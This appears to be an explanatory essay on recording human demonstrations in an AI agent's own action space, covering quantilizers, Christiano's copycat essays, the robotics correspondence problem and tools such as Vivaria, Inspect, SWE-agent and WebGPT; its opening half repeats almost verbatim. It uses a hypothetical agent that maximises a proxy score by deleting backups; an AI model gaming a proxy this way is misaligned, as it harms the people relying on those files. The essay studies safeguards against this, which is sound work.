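# Collecting human demonstrations through an AI agent's own interface

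## What does it mean to demonstrate a task through an AI agent's interface?

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a machine a behaviour from examples of a person performing a task. Roboticists have worked on it since at least the 1990s, and developers of language-model agents now use it too. An agent here is an AI system that acts step by step through a fixed set of commands or controls. Its interface is everything it uses to receive information and act, such as a shell (a text window that accepts typed commands and prints replies), an API (a set of calls that one program can make to another), a web browser, or the motor commands of a robot arm. The action space is the set of all actions the interface accepts. The demonstrator is the person who performs the task, and the demonstration is the recorded sequence of what the demonstrator was shown and did in response.

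People can demonstrate a task for an AI agent by working as they normally would, with their usual tools or their own hands (their native behaviour), and an engineer can then convert the result into the agent's actions. Or they can use the agent's own interface, so that each action they take is already one the agent can take. This removes the need for conversion, but it also changes the person's situation, and they may not act as they would have without the agent's controls.

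An agent might have to clear space on a company's web server, whose disk is almost full, using only a shell. To learn what a person would do, the company gives an administrator the same shell and nothing else. She lists the largest directories, reads their sizes, looks into a few log files, deletes the oldest ones and checks the disk again. The demonstration is the sequence of text on her screen and commands she types in reply. Ordinarily she might have opened a graphical map of the disk, dragged some folders to the bin and asked a colleague whether anybody still needed last year's backups, but she can't do those things through the shell.

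The standard notation comes from a robotics paper, *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009). TU Eindhoven's *A summary of "A Survey of Robot Learning From Demonstration"* explains that the world has states $s$ and actions $a$, the learner sees only an observation $z = M(s)$, and a policy $\pi$ picks an action for each observation. A demonstration is a list of pairs $(z_1, a_1), (z_2, a_2), \dots$ On the server, $s$ includes every file on the disk and everything the company relies on them for, while $z$ is some lines of text.

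*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates a clean interface with a video-game player who observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. It contrasts him with real agents, which are part of the world they act on and have less clearly defined channels for observing and acting. The administrator is between these two cases. She sends her commands through the shell but is not part of it.

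### What the human record is for: the quantilizer

Some proposals for safe agents, most clearly the quantilizer, depend on demonstrations that are faithful to human habits. This faithfulness would matter little if the aim were only to get a competent agent.

Suppose the company scores its agent by gigabytes freed. This score is a proxy utility, an imperfect measure that leaves out things the company cares about, such as keeping its backups. An agent that maximises the score deletes the backups because they are large. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises. The agent starts with a distribution over actions, for instance one that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. It ranks the actions by proxy utility, then picks at random from the top slice instead of taking the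 very best.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a precise version in which the base distribution $D$ comes from human demonstrations. Fix a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up base probability, until the total reaches $q$. The action at which this happens is the cut. The quantilizer's distribution $Q$ is then:

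- $Q(a) = D(a)/q$ for every action above the cut;
- at the cut, whatever probability is left over, so that the total is 1;
- $Q(a) = 0$ below the cut.

With $q = 1$ this is plain imitation of the demonstrators. As $q$ shrinks towards 0 it becomes optimisation, but only over actions that the demonstrators have some chance of taking.

This is interesting because no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the humans, that is, $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action $a$. Actions above the cut have $Q(a) = D(a)/q$ and actions below it have $Q(a) = 0$, so the bound holds for both. Let $a^*$ be the action at the cut, and let $T$ be the total base probability of everything above it. By construction, $D(a^*) + T \ge q$. Dividing by $q$ and rearranging gives $D(a^*)/q \ge 1 - T/q$. The right-hand side is $Q(a^*)$, so the bound holds at the cut too.

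Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost at all, including one that nobody has thought of or written down. Then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the humans whose actions it samples, whatever the harm consists of. This step requires harm to be non-negative, because the inequality can fail term by term when values are negative.

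Here is the server again, with invented numbers. Each row is a complete plan for clearing space.

| Plan | Share of administrators ($D$) | Space freed (proxy utility) | Hidden harm | Probability under $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backup directory | 0.01 | 200 GB | 100 | 0.10 |
| Remove unused software images | 0.14 | 25 GB | 0 | 0.90 |
| Delete old logs | 0.35 | 8 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Empty the package cache | 0.50 | 2 GB | 0 | 0 |

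The administrators free 9.3 GB on average and cause an expected harm of 1. The quantilizer frees 42.5 GB and causes an expected harm of 10. This equals the bound because all the harm is in the top-scoring plan. A maximiser would free 200 GB and cause a harm of 100 every time.

Carey restates the guarantee in terms of true performance, which is the sum of the proxy utility $U$ and an unstated remainder $I$. If $I$ is never positive (the score may overlook harms but not benefits) and the demonstrations lose at most $k$ to it on average, then the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least $E_Q[U] - k/q$. The reasoning behind $k$ is that a teacher may leave a requirement out of the instructions but must then show it in the demonstrations. In the server example, nobody wrote "keep the backups" into the score, so that requirement appears only in what 99 out of 100 administrators do. If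 the unstated part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation ($q = 1$) keeps a guarantee.

Three features of this result bear on how one collects the demonstrations.

The bound is relative to $D$, however $D$ was collected. If an awkward shell made administrators twice as likely to delete the backup directory, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the quantilizer's expected harm would rise from 10 to 20 and the theorem would still hold. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes the reference distribution as marking out the domain in which the proxy is well-behaved, and gives the choices humans make as an example. Choices that humans make only when working through an agent's interface may mark out a different domain.

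Carey shows that if a strategy gives any probability to an action that demonstrators never take ($D(a) = 0$), there are unstated costs under which its performance is unboundedly bad. So $D$ has to be a distribution over actions the agent can take. An agent that has only a shell can't drag a folder to the bin. If a program converts the dragging into a command, the guarantee covers the agent's commands only to the extent that the conversion is correct. This is the theoretical case for letting people demonstrate tasks in the agent's own action space.

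Last, the table treats a whole plan as one action, just as Carey treats an entire policy as the action in tasks with many steps. If an agent quantilized separately at each command, the factor could compound, reaching up to $1/q^n$ after $n$ commands. MIRI also says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

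### Acting by different means

All this assumes that "what a human would do in the AI's position" has a definite meaning. It more or less does when the person and the machine can act in the same ways. But the administrator can use her hands, ask colleagues and remember last week, while the agent has only a shell. It is unclear whether we should imagine her limited to the shell or the agent with her abilities. If she would have asked a colleague, it is also unclear what the equivalent action is for the agent.

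In *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raises this question about what he calls a copycat, an agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. He proposes having the user operate the AI by remote control. The user still pursues their own interests, but all their outputs have the same format as the AI's. People can then answer the hypothetical question by observing the user. On a server, for example, "what would a human do here?" becomes "what does this administrator type into this shell?"

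One objection Christiano raises himself is that the person has inputs the AI lacks. He answers briefly that the predictor can still try to guess the person's behaviour from whatever readings the AI does have. If administrators delete a certain directory seven times in ten after seeing a certain listing, the right prediction is a 70% chance of deletion. But that prediction is little help when the deletion was safe because of something the agent couldn't see.

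The person may also be bad at the task. Robotic control systems already do things that would be very hard for someone steering the robot manually, and Christiano expects this problem to get worse as AI systems gain abilities that people lack. He suspects the remedy is to imitate a person who has help from another AI, which could handle the basic motions, for example. He also argues that ordinary AI techniques can help predict what a human will do, in response to the complaint that such prediction is a roundabout way to solve a problem. For instance, a planning algorithm might help guess what plan a person will follow.

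In return, you are supposed to get a copycat that "never does anything you wouldn't do". Researchers dispute whether this would hold for a very capable imitator of humans. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) address six published arguments that such an imitator could threaten human extinction and explain why they think each is wrong. That debate is about what a learning algorithm does with its data, while remote control concerns the earlier question of whether the data show what a human would do.

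Christiano himself ultimately argues against the copycat, because of a problem that remains even when the human and the robot share an output format. Suppose a person stacks blocks, and the stack stands after about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and collapses in the rest. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. If it fails in a fraction $p$ of its trials, the chance that robot and person do the same thing is $0.05p$, so the robot's closest imitation is to fail every time. Other natural measures of similarity give the same result. Everybody wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but no human demonstration shows that.

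The example is even worse for a quantilizer, though Christiano does not extend it to one. The human base distribution assigns probability 0.95 to fast success, 0.05 to collapse and 0 to slow success. The robot can produce only collapse or slow success, and the bound does not cover slow success.

Does driving the robot by remote control help? I think the answer has to depend on why the robot is slow.

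## What does it mean to demonstrate a task through an AI agent's interface?

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a machine a behaviour from examples of a person performing a task. Roboticists have worked on it since at least the 1990s, and developers of language-model agents now use it too. An agent is an AI system that acts step by step through a fixed set of commands or controls. It receives all its information and takes all its actions through its interface, which may be a shell (a text window that accepts typed commands and prints replies), an API (a set of calls that one program can make to another), a web browser, or the motor commands of a robot arm. The action space is the set of all actions the interface accepts. The demonstrator is the person who performs the task, and the demonstration is the recorded sequence of what the demonstrator observed and did.

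People can demonstrate a task to an AI agent in two ways. They can work as they normally would, with their usual tools or their own hands (their native behaviour), and an engineer can convert the result into the agent's actions afterwards. Or they can use the agent's own interface, so that each action they take is already one the agent can take. This removes the conversion, but people may act differently when they work through the agent's controls.

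Suppose an agent has to clear space on a company's web server, whose disk is almost full, and can use only a shell. To learn how a person would do this, the company gives an administrator the same shell and nothing else. She lists the largest directories, reads their sizes, looks into a few log files, deletes the oldest ones and checks the disk again. The demonstration is the sequence of text shown on the screen and commands she types in reply. On an ordinary day she might have opened a graphical map of the disk, dragged some folders to the bin and asked a colleague whether anybody still needed last year's backups, but she can't do these things through the shell.

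The standard notation comes from a robotics paper, *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009). In TU Eindhoven's *A summary of "A Survey of Robot Learning From Demonstration"*, the world has states $s$ and actions $a$, the learner sees only an observation $z = M(s)$, and a policy $\pi$ picks an action for each observation. A demonstration is a list of pairs $(z_1, a_1), (z_2, a_2), \dots$ On the server, $s$ includes every file on the disk and everything the company relies on them for, while $z$ is some lines of text.

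*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates a clean interface with a video-game player who observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. It contrasts him with real agents, which are part of the world they act on and have less tidy channels for observing and affecting it. The administrator is somewhere in between, because her commands pass through the shell but she exists outside it.

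### What the human record is for: the quantilizer

Some proposals for safe agents, such as the quantilizer, need demonstrations that are faithful to human habits. Faithfulness would matter little if the aim were only to get a competent agent.

Suppose the company scores its agent by gigabytes freed. This score is a proxy utility, an imperfect measure that leaves out things the company cares about, such as keeping its backups. An agent that maximises it deletes the backups because they are large. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative, which MIRI's *New paper* summarises. Her method starts from a distribution over actions, for instance one that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The agent ranks the actions by proxy utility, then picks at random from the top slice instead of taking the highest-ranked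 action.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a precise version in which the base distribution $D$ comes from human demonstrations. Fix a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up base probability, until the total reaches $q$. The action at which this happens is the cut. The quantilizer's distribution $Q$ is then:

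- $Q(a) = D(a)/q$ for every action above the cut;
- at the cut, whatever probability remains, so that the total is 1;
- $Q(a) = 0$ below the cut.

With $q = 1$, this is plain imitation of the demonstrators. As $q$ shrinks towards 0, it becomes optimisation, but only over things the demonstrators have some chance of doing.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the humans, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action $a$. This is immediate above the cut and trivial below it. Let $a^*$ be the action at the cut, and let $T$ be the total base probability of all actions above it. By construction, $D(a^*) + T \ge q$. Dividing by $q$ and rearranging gives $D(a^*)/q \ge 1 - T/q$, and the right-hand side is $Q(a^*)$.

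Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be any cost at all, including one that nobody has thought of or written down. Then

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the humans it draws on, whatever kind of harm it is. This step requires harm to be non-negative, because the inequality can fail for individual terms when harm is negative.

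Here is the server again, with invented numbers. Each row is a complete plan for clearing space.

| Plan | Share of administrators ($D$) | Space freed (proxy utility) | Hidden harm | Probability under $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backup directory | 0.01 | 200 GB | 100 | 0.10 |
| Remove unused software images | 0.14 | 25 GB | 0 | 0.90 |
| Delete old logs | 0.35 | 8 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Empty the package cache | 0.50 | 2 GB | 0 | 0 |

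The administrators free 9.3 GB on average and cause an expected harm of 1. The quantilizer frees 42.5 GB and causes an expected harm of 10, which exactly equals the bound because all the harm is in the top-scoring plan. A maximiser would free 200 GB and cause a harm of 100 every time.

Carey restates the guarantee in terms of true performance, which is the sum of the proxy utility $U$ and an unstated remainder $I$. If $I$ is never positive (the score may overlook harms but not benefits) and the demonstrations lose at most $k$ to it on average, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least $E_Q[U] - k/q$. The bound $k$ assumes that a teacher who leaves a requirement out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations. In the server example, nobody wrote "keep the backups" into the score, so that requirement appears only in the behavior of the 99 administrators out of 100 who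 keep them. If $I$ can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, there is no guarantee for any $q$ below 1, so only plain imitation has one.

The bound on the quantilizer's expected harm is relative to $D$, however $D$ was collected. If an awkward shell raised the probability that administrators delete the backup directory from 0.01 to 0.02, the quantilizer's expected harm would rise from 10 to 20 and the theorem would still hold. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, Kosoy describes the reference distribution as defining the domain in which the proxy is well-behaved, and gives the choices humans make as an example. The choices humans make through an agent's interface may define a different domain.

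Carey shows that if a strategy gives any probability to an action that demonstrators never take ($D(a) = 0$), there are unstated costs under which its performance is unboundedly bad. So $D$ has to be a distribution over actions the agent can take. A demonstration of dragging a folder to the bin is no use to an agent that has only a shell. If a program converts the dragging into a command, the guarantee covers the agent's commands only to the extent that the conversion is correct. This is the theoretical case for having people demonstrate tasks in the agent's own action space.

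The table treats a whole plan as one action, as Carey does for tasks with many steps, where the "action" is an entire policy. An agent that quantilized separately at each command could multiply the factor each time, up to $1/q^n$ after $n$ commands. MIRI also lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly, along with cases where ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

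### Acting by different means

All this assumes that "what a human would do in the AI's position" has a definite meaning. It more or less does when the person and the machine have the same means of acting. But the administrator can use her hands, talk to colleagues and remember last week, while the agent has only a shell. Should we imagine her limited to the agent's shell, or the agent able to do everything she can? If she would have asked a colleague, what is the equivalent action for the agent?

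In *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on AI control, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raises this question about a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. His answer is to have the user operate the AI by remote control. The user still pursues their own interests, but everything they output has the same format as the AI's outputs. For an agent that manages a server, the hypothetical question "what would a human do here?" then becomes "what does this administrator type into this shell?", which somebody can settle by watching.

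One objection Christiano raises himself is that the person has inputs the AI lacks. He replies briefly that the predictor can still try to guess the person's behaviour from whatever inputs the AI does have. If administrators delete a certain directory seven times in ten after seeing a certain listing, the right prediction is a 70% chance of deletion. But that prediction doesn't help the agent much when the deletion was safe because of something the agent couldn't see.

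The person may also be bad at the task. Robotic control systems already do things that would be very hard for a person steering the robot by hand, and Christiano expects the problem to get worse as AI systems gain abilities that people lack. He suspects the remedy is to imitate a person who has help from another AI. He also argues that ordinary AI techniques can help predict what a person will do, in response to the objection that predicting a human is a roundabout way to solve a problem. For example, a planning algorithm might help predict which plan a person will follow.

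The promised benefit of the copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Researchers disagree about whether a very capable imitator of humans would be safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six published arguments that such an imitator could threaten human extinction and explain why they think each is mistaken. That debate is about what a learning algorithm does with its data, while remote control concerns the earlier question of whether the data show what a human would do.

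Christiano himself ends up opposing the copycat because of a problem that a shared output format does not remove. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the rest. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as a person does. If the robot fails in a fraction $p$ of its trials, the chance that it and the person do the same thing is $0.05p$, so by this measure it imitates the person best when it fails every time. Other natural measures of similarity lead to the same conclusion. Everybody wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, but no human demonstration shows that.

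Christiano does not apply the example to quantilizers, but it transfers easily. The human base distribution assigns probability 0.95 to fast success, 0.05 to collapse and 0 to slow success. The robot can produce only collapse or slow success, and the bound does not cover slow success.

Driving the robot by remote control helps if the robot is slow because its motors are slow. The operator will then be slow too, so the record will contain many 10-second stacks, and a quantilizer will have good demonstrations to choose from. Remote control doesn't help if the motors are fast but the learned controller can't use that speed. A skilled operator will still stack in 3 seconds, and the robot still won't be able to copy it. In that case, the operator and the robot can issue the same commands, but the robot can't use them to achieve the same results.

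In Christiano's follow-up, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the person does the task in a way designed to be easy to imitate. He describes this as a game with three players. Hugh, a human, must always achieve the task, and within that constraint he tries to pass for the machine. Arthur, an AI, knows nothing about the task and tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, another AI, guesses which is which. If Eva can no longer tell them apart, Arthur must be succeeding, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva can tell success from failure. The scheme works only for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can do in the same way. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, they share no way of moving, so the scheme fails for tasks that require movement.

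Another essay in the series, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, observes that researchers tend to pick tasks that available systems can accomplish, by means that those systems can imitate. An administrator working through the agent's shell also adapts to the machine, whether or not she intends to. The interface limits her, so the company records less than she is capable of, though the recording may still show what she was trying to achieve.

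### Two mappings from robotics

Roboticists encountered the same difficulty earlier and named it the correspondence problem. Chernova and Thomaz, in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, describe it as finding a mapping between teacher and learner that transfers information between them. The mapping is needed because a camera doesn't register changes the way an eye does, and a gripper doesn't apply force the way a hand does. Argall and colleagues split the mapping in two. The record mapping runs from what the teacher experienced and did to what the dataset contains. The embodiment mapping runs from the dataset to what the robot would observe and execute. Either mapping can be the identity, which means that step requires no translation.

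In teleoperation, a person controls the robot through its own actuators while the robot's sensors record, so the actions need no translation, either to capture what the teacher did or to fit the robot's body. In shadowing, the robot records itself following the person's movements. The data fit the robot, but they capture the teacher's movements only as well as the robot tracks them. Sensors on the teacher's body record the movements directly, but somebody has to convert them for the robot's body. With a camera pointed at the teacher, both the movements and their conversion have to be estimated.

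The vocabulary applies to software only by analogy. The administrator working in the agent's shell is a teleoperator. If the company instead logged her clicks in her own graphical tools, the record would be exact, but the embodiment mapping would not be the identity because each click would have to be translated into a command. If the company filmed her screen, it would also have to infer her clicks from the video.

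This kind of conversion can change a demonstration considerably. *Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026) records people performing tasks with their own hands while wearing an iPhone on a headband, and turns the video into training data for robots with two-jaw grippers. The software reconstructs the hand, assigns the grasp to one of six types, and uses the type to work out where the jaws should close. It replaces the person's motion before the hand lines up for the grasp with a straight approach from the robot's starting position at 0.25 metres per second. It rejects a demonstration when the robot's joints have no valid solution for more than a fifth of the frames. The paper treats a pause before contact as something that does not need mapping. That is sensible for training a robot to pick up a cube, but the pause may be hesitation that a researcher studying human behaviour wanted to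 record.

Sharing hardware may not remove the need to convert a person's demonstration into robot actions. In *SEED-UMI* (2026), the person and the robot hand use the same exoskeleton, but the system still has to learn which robot joint positions correspond to which exoskeleton readings. It starts from exploratory movements of the robot, then replays each demonstration on the robot and uses the difference between the original and replayed readings as a correction.

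Teleoperation needs no mapping function, which Chernova and Thomaz count as one fewer source of error. They say the same of kinesthetic teaching, in which the teacher moves the robot's passive joints by hand, so the demonstration stays within the robot's abilities. But Calinon (2019) points out that users in kinesthetic teaching are not executing the task on their own and can control only a few joints at once, which often rules out highly dynamic movements.

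Akash and colleagues also compared the two approaches directly, with three adults and one task involving a cube. Robots trained on own-hand demonstrations succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 45.6% for demonstrations through a SpaceMouse (a desktop controller for steering in three dimensions) and 12.2% for a virtual-reality headset's controllers. Three people and one task are limited evidence, and the success rates of trained robots only indirectly measure how the interface affected the people. Still, the own-hand demonstrations produced better results even though they had to be converted by cutting and patching, so a demonstration can be in exactly the right format and still be bad.

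### What a shared action space leaves open

When the administrator works in the agent's shell, every command in the record is one the agent could issue. How much she knows, how skilled and cautious she is, and how well she represents other people are separate matters, and each can change the probabilities in $D$ without the others changing.

A demonstrator may skip a directory called "old" because she remembers that it holds the only copy of the customer invoices. The agent lacks this information when it reads the same listing. The recorded pair $(z, a)$ is accurate, but the observation $z$ doesn't contain the reason for the action $a$.

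A demonstrator may also know what she wants but fail to put it into commands. Someone who manages disks with a mouse all day can type a stray space before the asterisk in a delete command and delete everything in the current directory. Unless somebody removes this slip, it enters $D$ with the same weight as the actions she intended.

A demonstrator may become more or less cautious even if her knowledge and fluency stay the same. On the live server, she might back up a directory before deleting it. On a disposable duplicate that the company set up for recording, a mistake does no harm, so she may not bother. If she knows that an agent will learn from every keystroke, she may check everything twice.

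She is also only one administrator, and "what a human would do" depends on which humans are chosen. They could be the company's senior staff, contractors paid by the hour to do recorded shell work, or the people whose files are on the disk. Suppose 1 in 100 of the senior staff would delete the backups, and 5 in 100 of the contractors. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would then delete them 10% of the time if it learned from the senior staff and 50% of the time if it learned from the contractors, even though the shell is the same and the same theorem applies.

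## How is a person put in the agent's place?

The instruction to work "in the agent's shell" doesn't specify how the administrator gets access to it. A language-model agent runs as a loop. A program called the scaffold sends the model a request containing the instructions, the history so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with text that usually includes a tool call, such as a shell command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the history and sends the next request.

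The administrator can take the model's place and answer each request herself. She can also bypass the loop and log in to the machine the agent would have used, or work through a front end that gives people a display and controls for the agent's commands. The further she moves from the model's position, the more comfortable she is likely to be, but the more somebody has to reconstruct afterwards.

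### Answering in the model's position

In the most literal substitution, a person answers the agent's requests in place of the language model. *Human*, a small open-source project from vibe-agi, does this with a server that accepts the same requests as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A developer gives a coding agent the server's address, and each request the agent makes appears in somebody's browser. That person reads it, types an answer or fills in tool calls, and sends the reply. The agent receives the reply in the usual format and runs the calls in its own workspace. The project's tests cover the coding agents Claude Code, OpenCode and Codex.

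On the web server, the administrator would read the instruction to free some space, enter a command that lists the largest directories, and find the listing in the next request. Each observation $z$ is a request that a model could have received, and each action $a$ is a tool call in the agent's own format, so nobody has to translate the demonstrations. The server keeps the sessions in a database but has no export tool yet, so anyone who wants them as training data has to extract them.

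Even this tool has a looser option, in which the person edits a copy of the project's files on their own machine and the server delivers the changes as the agent's own write and edit calls. Those calls are valid agent actions, but the person didn't choose them. If the person changes six lines and then restores two, the agent receives only the finished edit.

Cua, a toolkit for agents that operate a whole desktop, does the same for mouse and keyboard. Cua's *Human-in-the-Loop* tells developers to write "human/human" where a model's name would normally go. The agent then waits for a person to perform each action. The person selects a pending request from a list on a web page, looks at a screenshot, and either clicks on the picture or picks an action from a menu, such as typing or pressing a key. The software saves the screenshots and actions together as a trajectory. Because the person works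 from still pictures, she has to ask for another screenshot to see changes she could watch on her own desktop, such as a menu opening or a progress bar moving. *Human-in-the-Loop* also suggests the setting for jobs unrelated to imitation, such as finding the step at which an automated login fails or getting past a CAPTCHA.

In a variant of this setting, a second model finds the buttons and fields on the screen, and the person only decides which to use. This is close to the AI-assisted demonstrator that Christiano suggested. The person can no longer slip by missing a small icon with the pointer. But the base distribution $D$ then describes a person and a model working together, and if the model overlooks a "Cancel" button, the person may never press it.

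METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, built Vivaria, a platform for running agents on test tasks. Its *Comparison with Inspect*, last updated in August 2024, lists built-in support in Vivaria for humans choosing an agent's next action. *How to run an agent on a task*, also from METR, explains that an operator switches this on by starting a run in "intervention mode". The mode applies only to certain actions, and only if the agent's code calls `rate_options` or `get_input`, so the agent's programmer decides at which steps a person can intervene.

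Vivaria supports agents that generate several possible next actions and then choose between them, and a person can rate those options, comment on them or ask for more. Suppose the administrator, working on her own, would begin by checking the backup schedule in 60% of cases. If a model proposes four commands and none of them checks the schedule, the probability that she chooses that action falls to 0, and Carey's guarantee no longer applies. Asking for more options helps only if the model eventually proposes the check. Vivaria also lets a person approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it, but this yields even less, since she only answers yes or no to an action the agent proposed.

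On the other hand, Vivaria lets users return to an earlier point in a run and continue from there, which would be very useful for estimating $D$. To learn how likely people are to take each action in a given situation, a researcher needs several people's choices in that same situation, but two administrators who start from the same disk will be looking at different screens after a few commands. With Vivaria, a researcher could in principle show ten administrators the same history and record what each does next, though the researcher would also have to restore the files on the disk.

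Vivaria stores its results in a database, along with the requests and responses, the agent's actions and what it observed. METR says in *Vivaria* that it is moving its own work to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and recommends Inspect for new projects. Vivaria remains available as open-source software, with little new development.

Typing in the model's format can be laborious. SWE-agent is a programming agent that works through a small set of special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. Princeton NLP's *Changing the demonstrations*, its 2024 documentation, describes a mode in which a person replaces the model. At every turn the person types a thought, marks where it ends, and types a single command. To change text, they enter a range of line numbers, write the replacement, type `end_of_edit` on a line of its own and press return. A script converts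 the finished trajectory into a demonstration for the model.

SWE-agent's demonstrators write down a thought before each command, so the record includes the reasons they gave at the time. But few people explain every command in ordinary work, and having to do so may change what they decide. A second mode skips the thoughts, but the documentation suggests it for debugging. The instructions also tell users to edit the demonstration by hand to suit their purpose. This is harmless if the aim is to teach a model the command format, but the edited file is no longer evidence of how often people do something.

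All of this comes from documentation, which establishes what somebody could collect with these tools and says little about how often anyone does.

### The agent's machine and the person's own tools

Inspect's built-in setup for people leaves out the agent loop but keeps the same task data, scoring and sandbox, a closed-off Linux environment where mistakes can't damage anything outside. UK AISI's *Human Agent* describes this setup as a way to obtain human baselines, which are people's results on the same tasks that researchers give to models.

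The administrator would start by logging in to the sandbox with a command that Inspect prints on the screen. She could use a plain terminal or open the sandbox in VS Code, a popular graphical code editor. Inspect installs a few extra commands for her:

- `task instructions` displays the assignment, which is also in a text file in her working directory.
- `task start` and `task stop` run and pause a clock, and `task status` displays it.
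- `task note` adds a remark to the record.
- `task submit` hands in an answer, and `task quit` ends the attempt without one.

If the researcher allows it, she can also check her score on a possible answer before submitting. This option is off by default.

Between these commands she works however she likes. Inspect records her terminal with `script`, a standard Linux program that saves what appears on screen, so a researcher can replay the session later. The recording doesn't divide her work into tool calls. A typical agent sends a complete command and receives the complete output, whereas a person presses the up arrow to recall an old command, uses the tab key to finish a file name, or opens a log in a viewer, pages through it and quits halfway. Somebody has to decide which tool calls these keystrokes correspond to. In the roboticists' terms, the embodiment mapping isn't close to the identity,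 even though the record mapping may be.

Some of her work may not appear in the terminal. If she edits a configuration file in a VS Code window, a recording of the terminal shows the old and new versions only if she displays them there, and it doesn't show the edits being made. The documentation also allows people to look things up in a web browser outside the sandbox. If she read a forum post about a directory that is dangerous to delete, the recording would show her avoiding the directory for no visible reason. Because she can pause the clock, the recorded working time may not include all her thinking.

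The interface matters little for a human baseline. A researcher who wants to know whether people can solve a task, and how long they need, can let them use whatever editor they prefer. Comparing a model with a person struggling with an unfamiliar editor would even be unfair. But someone must convert a session in another editor into the agent's actions before a quantilizer can use it.

AISI requires the task data to contain the full instructions, and it warns that many existing tasks put part of them in the program that prompts the model instead. A person who logs in to the sandbox never receives that part, so the institute had to modify a set of hacking exercises before people could attempt them. Someone who answers in the model's position does receive it, because it arrives with the request.

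Inspect allows a stricter substitution. METR noted in 2024 that users could write their own component to ask a human for the agent's next action. METR has also long used the looser arrangement, hiring experts to solve tasks in environments with no agent running. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* describes how operators can interrupt a running agent and send it a message. Inspect correctly logs this as a message from a user, since the operator is instructing the agent rather than acting in its place.

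### A front end over the agent's commands

In 2021, OpenAI taught its language model GPT-3 to research questions on the web, and for this it needed examples of people doing research with the model's own commands. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, in *WebGPT*, explain that a model trained only on ordinary text doesn't know what a valid command looks like. They built a text-only browser. At each step the model receives a written summary with the question, the passages it has quoted so far, its past actions, the title and visible text of the current page, and the number of actions it has left. It must then issue one of these commands:

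| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Displays results from the Bing search engine |
| Clicked on link, with the link's number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference if it is on the page |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with 1, 2 or 3 | Scrolls that many steps |
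| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Ends the browsing and begins the answer |
| End: Nonsense, Controversial | Ends the browsing without an answer |

Anything else the model writes has no effect but still uses up an action. Once it stops browsing, it writes its answer using only the question and the saved quotations.

OpenAI gave contractors a graphical browser instead of asking them to read these summaries and type the commands, the approach SWE-agent's developers later took. The browser displayed "essentially the same information" and allowed any valid action. When a contractor clicked or scrolled, the matching command went into the training data. Nakano and colleagues then used behaviour cloning, training a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from the recorded information.

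Of the 6,209 demonstrations collected, 5,711 answered questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The rest answered trivia questions, school science questions and a few other kinds. The average demonstration took about 15 minutes, so the full set took roughly 1,550 hours. Ten contractors came from the freelance platform Upwork and 46 from Surge AI, a company that supplies human data to AI developers. These 56 people produced both the demonstrations and a larger set of comparisons between answers, though a few of them did much of the work. Most had at least an undergraduate degree.

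Each contractor received a video and a detailed instruction document. OpenAI put candidates through a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. It paid by the hour rather than by the task, which gave contractors less reason to hurry. It also surveyed everyone who completed at least 32 tasks and asked, among other things, whether they had found any shortcuts. This was useful to ask because a model cloned from the contractors' demonstrations also learns the shortcuts they take to save effort.

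As a rule, contractors had the same information and the same actions as the model. The team names two exceptions.

One difference between the person and the model is memory. The model's only information about earlier steps is in the summary, so OpenAI added a list of past actions to the model's text. It left the list out of the contractors' display because people remember what they have just done, but they also remember what they have just read, which the list doesn't include.

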